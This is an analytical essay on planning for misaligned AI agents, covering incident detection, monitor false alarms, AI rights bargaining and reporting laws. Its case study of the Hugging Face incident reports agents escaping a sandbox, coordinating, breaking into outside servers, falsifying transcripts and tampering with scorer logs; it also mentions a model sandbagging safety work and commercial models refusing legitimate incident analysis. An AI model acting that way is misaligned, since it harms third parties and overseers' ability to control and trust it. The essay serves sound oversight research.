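Developers would need emergency plans less if they could train unwanted goals out of a model or detect them before release. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models could more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

This seems to conflict with the October review, in which situational awareness was the only property found implausible. The conflict is partly explained by the review's older evidence, but the two findings also concern different things. Full situational awareness means that a model knows what it is and can act on that knowledge, whereas a model may recognise a published test simply because the questions were in its training data. Either one undermines a test in much the same way. If a model behaves well because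 it recognises the questions, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

Training also has limits. In the most common method for aligning models, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Salib and Goldstein expect this method to work less well as agents become more capable, and quote a warning from OpenAI that people will not be able to judge reliably whether a million lines of very complicated code are safe to run. Uuk and colleagues accept that alignment techniques have improved in many areas, but say that researchers have not tested them enough on agents that work independently for long periods. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

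Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a model and progress in AI improves methods for detecting deception as well as models' ability to deceive. This is a fair point, and researchers have caught models deceiving them in experiments. But the third premise is only that training and testing will not be reliable, which is a modest claim when agents do so much work. If training prevented unwanted actions in 99.99% of tasks and agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, there would still be 1,000 unwanted actions every day. Nearly all of them might be trivial, but the purpose of planning is to deal with the few that are not.

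### Whether preparation pays

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, or leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive data. Arithmetic can show what someone has to believe to favour acting, but it can't remove the dilemma.

Take a plan that costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected saving is the reduction in the yearly probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The plan breaks even when

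reduction in probability = $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0001,

or 0.01 percentage points a year. All these figures are invented. They make planning look like an easy bargain, because one chance in 10,000 seems very small.

Whether it is small depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the plan. If the yearly probability is 0.1%, the plan has to prevent one catastrophe in ten to break even. If it is 0.01%, the plan has to prevent every one, and below that, even a perfect plan cannot pay for itself. The table gives the expected yearly saving, to compare with the cost of $1 billion.

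| Yearly probability without the plan | Plan prevents half of catastrophes | Plan prevents a tenth | Plan prevents a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion |

The size of the potential loss, which advocates of planning tend to stress, can't justify a plan that doesn't work. If nobody answers the emergency number, or the order to stop reaches only some of the copies, the plan may not reduce the probability of catastrophe at all. It then wastes $1 billion a year, whether the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion or a hundred times as much.

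A plan can also make things worse by breeding complacency. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the plan prevents a tenth of catastrophes, just enough to justify its $1 billion cost. Reassured by the plan, developers test less and deployers give their agents wider permissions, which raises the probability to 0.12% before counting the plan's one-tenth reduction. The expected yearly loss is then $10.8 billion, compared with $10 billion without the plan, even though the plan works as designed. The $1 billion cost is on top of that. The best protection is probably to test plans in realistic drills and tell people the results, so that they know when a plan is unreliable.

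Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of reasoning. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI catastrophes. The losses from restricting AI, including the benefits people forgo, are also uncertain, and some cannot be measured at all. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it is unclear how to measure the harm of violating that principle.

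The table supports their complaint about probabilities, since the results in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100. It helps a little to calculate how much the plan would have to reduce the risk to break even, and then ask whether it plausibly could, instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is. But whether the plan could reduce the risk by that much is also hard to judge.

A better reply is that many preparations are useful even if no catastrophe happens. Jackson argues that a country or company should judge AI by its net benefit after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. If the staff and controls in the example saved $1 billion a year by limiting ordinary incidents, the plan would pay for itself even if the probability of catastrophe were zero. This argument is strong for spare systems, incident reports and narrower permissions. It is much weaker for licences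 or bans, which cost more and whose benefits depend more on catastrophe being a real possibility. The fourth premise is therefore true of some policy instruments and may be false of others, so a government has to make the case for each one separately.

### Resilience first

Some people who accept most of the argument would still spend the money differently. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and keep working, and to reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They sort resilience measures into four groups. The first strengthens society in general, for instance by protecting the free press. The second builds expertise in government and funds research on risk. The third covers direct precautions such as early warnings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.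 They think these three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth, which includes releasing open-weight models and encouraging competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Their case against restriction is partly practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. They also think restriction is dangerous in itself. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. And a society that relies on restricting AI to a few organisations will be badly prepared when someone steals or leaks a model's weights.

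Jackson adds an economic argument that may appeal more to governments that want to move quickly on AI. A country that moves more slowly can be better off over time if it has fewer losses from incidents. For example, gaining $80 billion a year from AI and losing $10 billion to incidents is better than moving faster, gaining $100 billion and losing $40 billion.

Resilience has an advantage over most other instruments because it depends less on noticing misbehaviour or understanding its cause. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can cope with a misaligned agent, a hijacked one or a broken cable. But recovery is no use against irreversible harm, and Jackson mostly has in mind accidents that a country would survive. Strengthening a whole society is also slow, while a company can put an agent to work in an afternoon. The measures in the last of the four groups are the hardest to defend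 as precautions, because a government can later reverse its competition policy but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Making cooperation pay

A more surprising proposal is to give AI systems a reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model the relationship between people and a capable, misaligned AI system as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack by, for example, shutting the system down or retraining it, and the AI system can attack by permanently taking away people's power. The numbers are the payoffs for each outcome, with the AI system's first.

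| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI system leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If people attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. If people don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. A game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off is called a prisoner's dilemma.

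Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be deleted would do much to keep the peace. People could withdraw the right whenever it suited them, and small changes in the payoffs could determine whether it prevented conflict. An agreement not to fight would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue.

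One proposal is to give AI systems that pursue unwanted goals the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI system could then, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In a model of this arrangement, each trade gives each side 3 units and trades can be repeated, whereas an attack brings the attacker 5,000 units once and ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than an attack would have brought.

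The result depends heavily on how much both sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each round of trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the last, even an endless series has a limited total value of 3 ÷ *d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. The same holds if *d* is the chance that the arrangement collapses in each round. This limit allows for a fairly generous risk of collapse of about 20% a year if trades are daily, but only 0.06% a year if they are yearly, which few legal systems could guarantee. Both sides must also expect the trading to go on indefinitely, because if they knew which trade was the last, each would have a reason to attack before it.

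The rights do not remove the danger, even when the payoffs favour cooperation. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first, so each has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Agreement also depends on the balance of power. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect 40% and would prefer any agreement that gave it more. But if the AI system were sure to win with almost no losses, people would have little to offer it. The rights might help a system reach that position, since it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They would also withhold any right to reproduce or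 to keep activities private.

The game treats AI systems as a single player with settled aims and good judgement. Many of the failures planners face don't fit this description. An agent that archives customers' messages because its instructions were carelessly written has nothing to negotiate about. Bargaining can only help with agents that have lasting aims and can understand an offer and act on it.

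The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, considers a smaller version that a developer could try without changing the law. In Carlsmith's account, an AI system goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one, so a developer can reduce the risk by improving the cooperative option. For example, the developer might offer a model supervised computing time and a promise not to retrain it in return for revealing that it has been hiding its goals.

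A developer may not know what goals a misaligned model has. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, or saving a copy of the model and rewarding it later, when researchers can understand its motives better. The reward also has to favour cooperation over pretence, which the developer can encourage by rewarding only information that it can check. The size of the reward is a harder problem, because a deal would not be worth making if only a large share of the world's resources were enough. A very powerful system could also take what the developer was offering without cooperating. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about weaker systems whose aims are short-term or easy to satisfy.

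The model must also believe the offer. Researchers often test models with false information and staged temptations, and some have made offers they did not intend to keep. A model that has experienced this has good reason to distrust a genuine promise. Carlsmith recommends keeping one communication channel that nobody uses to deceive the model. This would take little effort, and if it led even one model to report its misalignment, the developer would learn something that ordinary tests might have missed. But rewarding the model with computing time or greater freedom also gives it more to misuse, so the developer would still need to limit what it could do.

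### Not building such systems

The simplest alternative is not to build agents that could do severe harm or resist correction. Salib and Goldstein say that a law forbidding such agents until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, but that it faces political, practical and international obstacles. They then ask what to do if development continues. Most of the planning literature likewise sets a ban aside and considers continued development, sometimes without acknowledging it.

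The option deserves more attention than that. It is the only one that makes the second premise false, and where it succeeds, nobody has to detect a dangerous agent in time, bargain with it or find all its copies. It need not mean giving up AI in general, which would be a very great loss because the benefits in medicine and science would go too. Uuk and colleagues mention a proposal by Anthony Aguirre (2025), who sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A government could forbid that combination and still allow a highly intelligent system that does one job, or a general one that only answers questions.

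Developers could also avoid certain training methods. Narayanan and Kapoor single out reinforcement learning that pursues one objective over a long period, which is notorious for reward hacking. They think agents trained this way would more likely be useless than dangerous in the real world, but they too favour research on alternatives.

A ban would be hard to enforce. A company that gives up a profitable kind of agent may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and a country may fear losing ground to its rivals in the same way. A temporary pause raises this problem in a milder form. A ban would also do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a government would still need a plan for existing agents. It would still need to detect violations in time, too, because inspectors would have to find a forbidden training run among many permitted ones. That search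 would become harder as the cost of training fell.

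## Noticing misbehaviour in time

Almost every instrument in a plan depends on someone noticing misbehaviour in time. That assumption has four parts:

1. The misbehaviour shows, either in tests or in use.
2. The records of what the agent did are accurate.
3. Someone who receives a warning acts on it.
4. There is still time to prevent serious harm.

If each of the four parts worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work at once only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the parts are not fully independent in practice, because people are slower to act on records they distrust. But a plan can be unreliable even when no part is obviously weak, and a company that spends its whole safety budget on better monitors may be improving the wrong part.

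### What to look for

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs, or on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and independent evaluators checked little of either. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection, and that governments share more information, including where large amounts of computing power are in use.

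The Institute for Security and Technology proposed seven such criteria in February 2026. It borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede a threat and then look for documented cases of each.

| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, manipulates operators, or coordinates with other AI systems to get round human control |
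| Deception | Systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving things out |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its authorised limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an aim that succeeded in training but is wrong in new conditions |
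| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment as deployment goes on |

The institute says that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real products. Some are harder to observe than others. An agent that acquires resources usually leaves traces in someone else's computer system, such as a login or a payment. Detecting drift requires comparing measurements of the system taken at different times. Scheming, by definition, looks like good behaviour, so a monitor that watches only what an agent does may find nothing until the agent acts on its real aim.

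Tests can also mislead. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in a test from how they behave in use. The usual fear is that they behave better in tests, but the Hugging Face incident suggests that they can also behave worse. OpenAI was testing models without the safeguards in the products its customers use. It later built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The original tests therefore brought out behaviour that customers would rarely have seen, which is a good reason to run such tests, provided that someone is watching them.

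Other misbehaviour leaves very little evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The agents worked in a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet and, for these tests, apart from one another.

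Both barriers had already failed during training runs in May. Agents began leaving messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time. Two of the institute's seven indicators were therefore visible more than six weeks before the break-in: agents had obtained unauthorised access and were coordinating in a way that got round human control.

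On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. The responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were communicating with one another and trying to reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity made a piece of shared software fail late on 4 July. After a further alert on 5 July, responders this time found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, repaired the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to the manufacturer. But the leaders in charge of the response did not yet appreciate that agents had been communicating, or what that meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the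 next day agents were back on the internet.

From there the agents got into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack.

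No person had asked the agents to do any of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would judge them. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to pass, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

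Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It had cut off the agents by 13 July. On 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it had reported it to the police.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The staff also found credentials belonging to Hugging Face, which confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. This allowed OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in, and it published the news the next day.

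OpenAI (2026) said in this first statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the activity on 19 July, but OpenAI also acknowledged in the statement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

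Published accounts disagree about when the incident began. A consultancy's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives 9 July, while OpenAI gives 8 July, when agents in the restarted tests reached the internet. The two companies' own statements are compatible because they date different events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers the actions that its investigators could recover, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, before the agents had entered the company's systems, to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face also says that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which puts their entry early on 11 July. OpenAI's chronology agrees, with a first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 that day.

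### Whether the records are accurate

Hugging Face's investigators had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them confusing. SANS, a security training organisation, describes logs full of agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malicious software. The investigators had to separate this material from the real damage, even though nobody had planted it to mislead them.

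The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need one.

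Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI had invited to examine the incident, found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. Both statements may be true if the transcripts and the logs are different records. Before a company relies on any of its records, it should know which ones an agent can change.

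Other records were incomplete. Both companies had published detailed accounts, but in September, two months after the break-in, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported many previously unknown behaviours, which its investigators had found using only public information.

Eurasia Review argues that a model's own account cannot establish that its behaviour was authorised, so operators need separate records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, and these records need to be protected from the AI system under supervision. Such protection can be hard to provide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents inside OpenAI's network were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If an agent used these credentials to impersonate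 a sensor, it might be able to corrupt the records that others rely on.

Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons through a task before acting. This is currently a surprisingly good record. The agents in the July incident wrote openly about what they were doing, sometimes noting that it was probably unauthorised. It is unclear how long this will last. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which had interviewed 25 experts, concluded that the foundations of current oversight methods are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. If models stop writing down their plans, or write down misleading ones, companies will need other evidence.

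### Whether anyone acts

The decision on 27 June is the most instructive part of the incident because only the judgement about what the warning meant was wrong. The other three parts of the assumption held: the behaviour was visible, the records were good enough for responders to find its source, and two weeks remained.

The mistake is understandable. A cybersecurity test is meant to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so the responders may have thought they had explained the activity once they traced it to the test. They also may not have known that colleagues had seen agents on the internet a month earlier, and each observation was less alarming alone than the two would have been together.

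Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to noze, several of the company's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority as they should have or connected them in time. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found that companies' safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They advised developers to write down escalation procedures and practise them regularly. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but in August it was still working out which behaviours require escalation and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its technical report says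 that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published on the same day says they "should have".

The company also announced that the most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is an improvement because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue after such an alert. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

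The rule might still not have stopped that test, depending on what staff count as a false alert. The alert on 27 June correctly indicated what the agents were doing, but someone who thought the behaviour was a normal part of the test could have called it a false positive well within half an hour. The rule would work better if only people outside the team running the test could dismiss a severe alert, or if some behaviours, such as unauthorised internet access, always required a pause. The rule also does little good if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says it is building a system to end tests automatically when staff do not respond.

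OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one. The company had also received two alerts before the break-in and still restarted the tests. SANS describes a recommendation that addresses this problem more directly: each agent should have a named human owner, and someone should have authority, agreed in advance, to shut it down.

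### How much time is left

In this case, there was plenty of time to intervene before the break-in. The worry that agents will act too fast for anyone to intervene applies more to the period after it had begun, when there was very little time.

| Opportunity to stop the tests | Time left before agents entered Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Late May, when an internal team saw the behaviour | About six weeks |
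| 27 June, the alert that staff investigated | 14 days |
| 5 July, the alert after the outage | 6 days |
| The alert that OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have raised | More than a day |

After 11 July, the agents needed less than 13 hours to extend their access from one machine to several groups of machines. A team that worked only office hours could have missed nearly the whole attack over a weekend. The new 30-minute rule would be quick enough for an attack at that speed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide, so a pause should come within about an hour. But if agents ever do the same in five minutes, any rule that waits for a person will be too slow.

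The UK's AI Security Institute had a much better outcome the same month. Eurasia Review reports that in 10 of the 122 runs of one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents did things on the live internet that nobody had approved. In one case an agent attempted to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting real-world harm. OpenAI, by comparison, took more than three weeks after the 27 June alert to decide to stop the ExploitGym tests permanently, although it acted quickly after the 19 July alert.

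The two cases are not entirely comparable. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out, and it was running 122 tests, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The hour also runs from when the institute noticed the transfers, so it measures how quickly people responded, not how long the agents had been misbehaving. Both matter, since a company that always responds within an hour may still take a week to notice misbehaviour.

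Companies also tend to quote averages, which can be misleading. Suppose a team stops 99 incidents in 10 minutes each but takes 48 hours to stop the hundredth. Its average is about 39 minutes, which sounds excellent, but the hundredth incident could be the most serious. Eurasia Review argues that an average should never hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline, and that operators must set limits in advance where events move faster than people can act.

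### False alarms

It may seem that companies could solve most of these problems by monitoring everything and investigating every alert. The difficulty is that serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that a developer carries out a million runs, of which 10 are bad, and that its monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Then:

- true alerts = 90% of 10 = 9
- false alerts = 1% of 999,990 ≈ 10,000

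The developer gets about 10,009 alerts, and only 9 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, are real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of runs correctly.

If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours. If the developer carries out a million runs a week, it needs 125 people working full time to find nine bad runs. On average, each of them would dismiss over a thousand alerts for every real one. They would probably stop paying close attention, and might well dismiss some of the nine.

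Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps. Flagging fewer good runs is more useful, but this often means missing more bad ones. The monitors below are hypothetical, and each checks the same million runs.

| Bad runs caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 5,000 |
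| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 55 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 7.5 |

A small team could easily handle the last monitor's alerts, but it would never hear about half of the bad runs. Another approach is to add a second automatic check. If it removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 100 false alerts and 8 true ones remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of the same model reading the same transcript would probably make the same mistakes.

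False alarms are less of a problem when bad runs are common or occur together. In the UK institute's test, where 10 of 122 runs were bad, the same monitor would be expected to produce 9 true alerts and about one false one. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents were misbehaving at once. If 30,000 agents had been running (the real figure was in the tens of thousands) and 700 had joined the attack, the monitor would have produced 630 true alerts and about 300 false ones. Hundreds of related alerts are also much easier to notice than a few scattered ones. False alarms are therefore a poor excuse for what happened in June, when OpenAI's staff had found the right alert and were looking at it. They are a bigger obstacle to catching a single agent that quietly does something wrong.

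Companies could have a monitor pause flagged runs automatically for someone to review later, instead of sending every alert straight to a person. In the original example, this would interrupt about 1% of runs. A developer can easily tolerate that in testing, where a paused run loses only a little time and computing power, and the Hugging Face attack began in testing. Stopping 1% of a hospital's agent tasks without warning would be much more serious. Regulators could reasonably expect automatic pauses in risky tests well before they expect them in ordinary use.

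A law that required companies to report every alert would overwhelm the regulator with false ones, so a duty to report should begin only after someone has checked the alert. A law that required only monitoring would not achieve much either, because a company could comply by buying a monitor and employing nobody to read its alerts. A regulator would do better to ask how many people are on duty at night, what they have the authority to stop and how long their slowest responses took. Keeping even one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours. A small company may find that hard to afford, which is an argument for shared monitoring services or for not letting its agents run unattended.

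Regulators should also be wary of claims about accuracy. In the example, a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of runs correctly, which is better than any monitor in the table. The figures that matter are the share of bad runs that a monitor catches and the share of good runs that it flags. The first is hard to measure when only 10 runs in a million are bad and nobody knows which they are. One solution is to test the monitor and the staff on duty together, by planting harmless imitations of bad runs among the real ones without telling the staff, and counting how many lead to a pause.

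## Reporting and investigating incidents

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew half of what had happened in the break-in, but they did not combine their information until 20 July. Reporting rules are meant to make such exchanges routine.

Incident reports can warn others, reveal trends or trigger a response. A warning can be a few lines long but has to arrive within hours. Trends show only across many reports that use the same definitions, though it matters little if those reports arrive a month late. A response requires a report with enough detail to act on, sent to someone with the power to act. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, which concerns high-risk AI systems, adds accountability to these aims. Accountability can interfere with the other aims, because a company that expects punishment for what it admits has a reason to admit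 less. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March, the governor signed what *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as the final version. Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, closely resembles both laws.

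The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

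The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
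- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in certain evaluations does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

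| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
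| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | The same as New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
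| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state duties apply to every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of those, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. Deployers have no duty to report, so a hospital whose scheduling agent ignores its orders need not tell these offices, although members of the public may file reports. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not reportable under this definition, even though the developer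 may never get the copies back. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should always be reportable, even when they cause no harm.

The laws also differ in what a report must contain. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Under the EU code, signatories report the chain of events, the harm, their response and eventually an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. They update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. An investigator would learn much more from a European report, though a state report could still serve as a warning.

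### Whether the Hugging Face incident counts

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so under the state laws the incident could count only as deception. Even that is uncertain, partly because of the exception for evaluations.

SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking, not deception, so on that reading the exception does not cover what the agents did to OpenAI's controls during the test. Nor does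 it apply to incidents that cause death or injury, which are reportable wherever they happen.

The difference matters because nearly all the cases that companies disclosed between July and October arose in training or testing. If developers could treat any evaluation as exempt, the deception clause would miss most incidents so far, including those involving models that nobody outside the company has seen. The narrow exception is sensible because developers might run fewer tests that tempt a model to lie if they had to report every lie. But the exception could also cover a model that deceives its testers as the test intended and then disables the company's real monitoring, since the whole episode happens within a test of deception. Legislators could close this gap by exempting only deception whose effects stay inside the test.

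The other parts of the deception clause are also in doubt. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators' findings in August strengthen the case for deception. The investigators told Forlini that the agents had run "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions", mainly to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI could still reply that a scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring", and that the agents did not alter the logs its monitors use.

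Arnold and Llerena think that increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove, because one break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. But the statute names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and both happened. The developer itself decides whether the risk increased, and it has to file a report only if it concludes that it did. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the law makes a developer establish, before it reports, the facts that reports are supposed to bring out.

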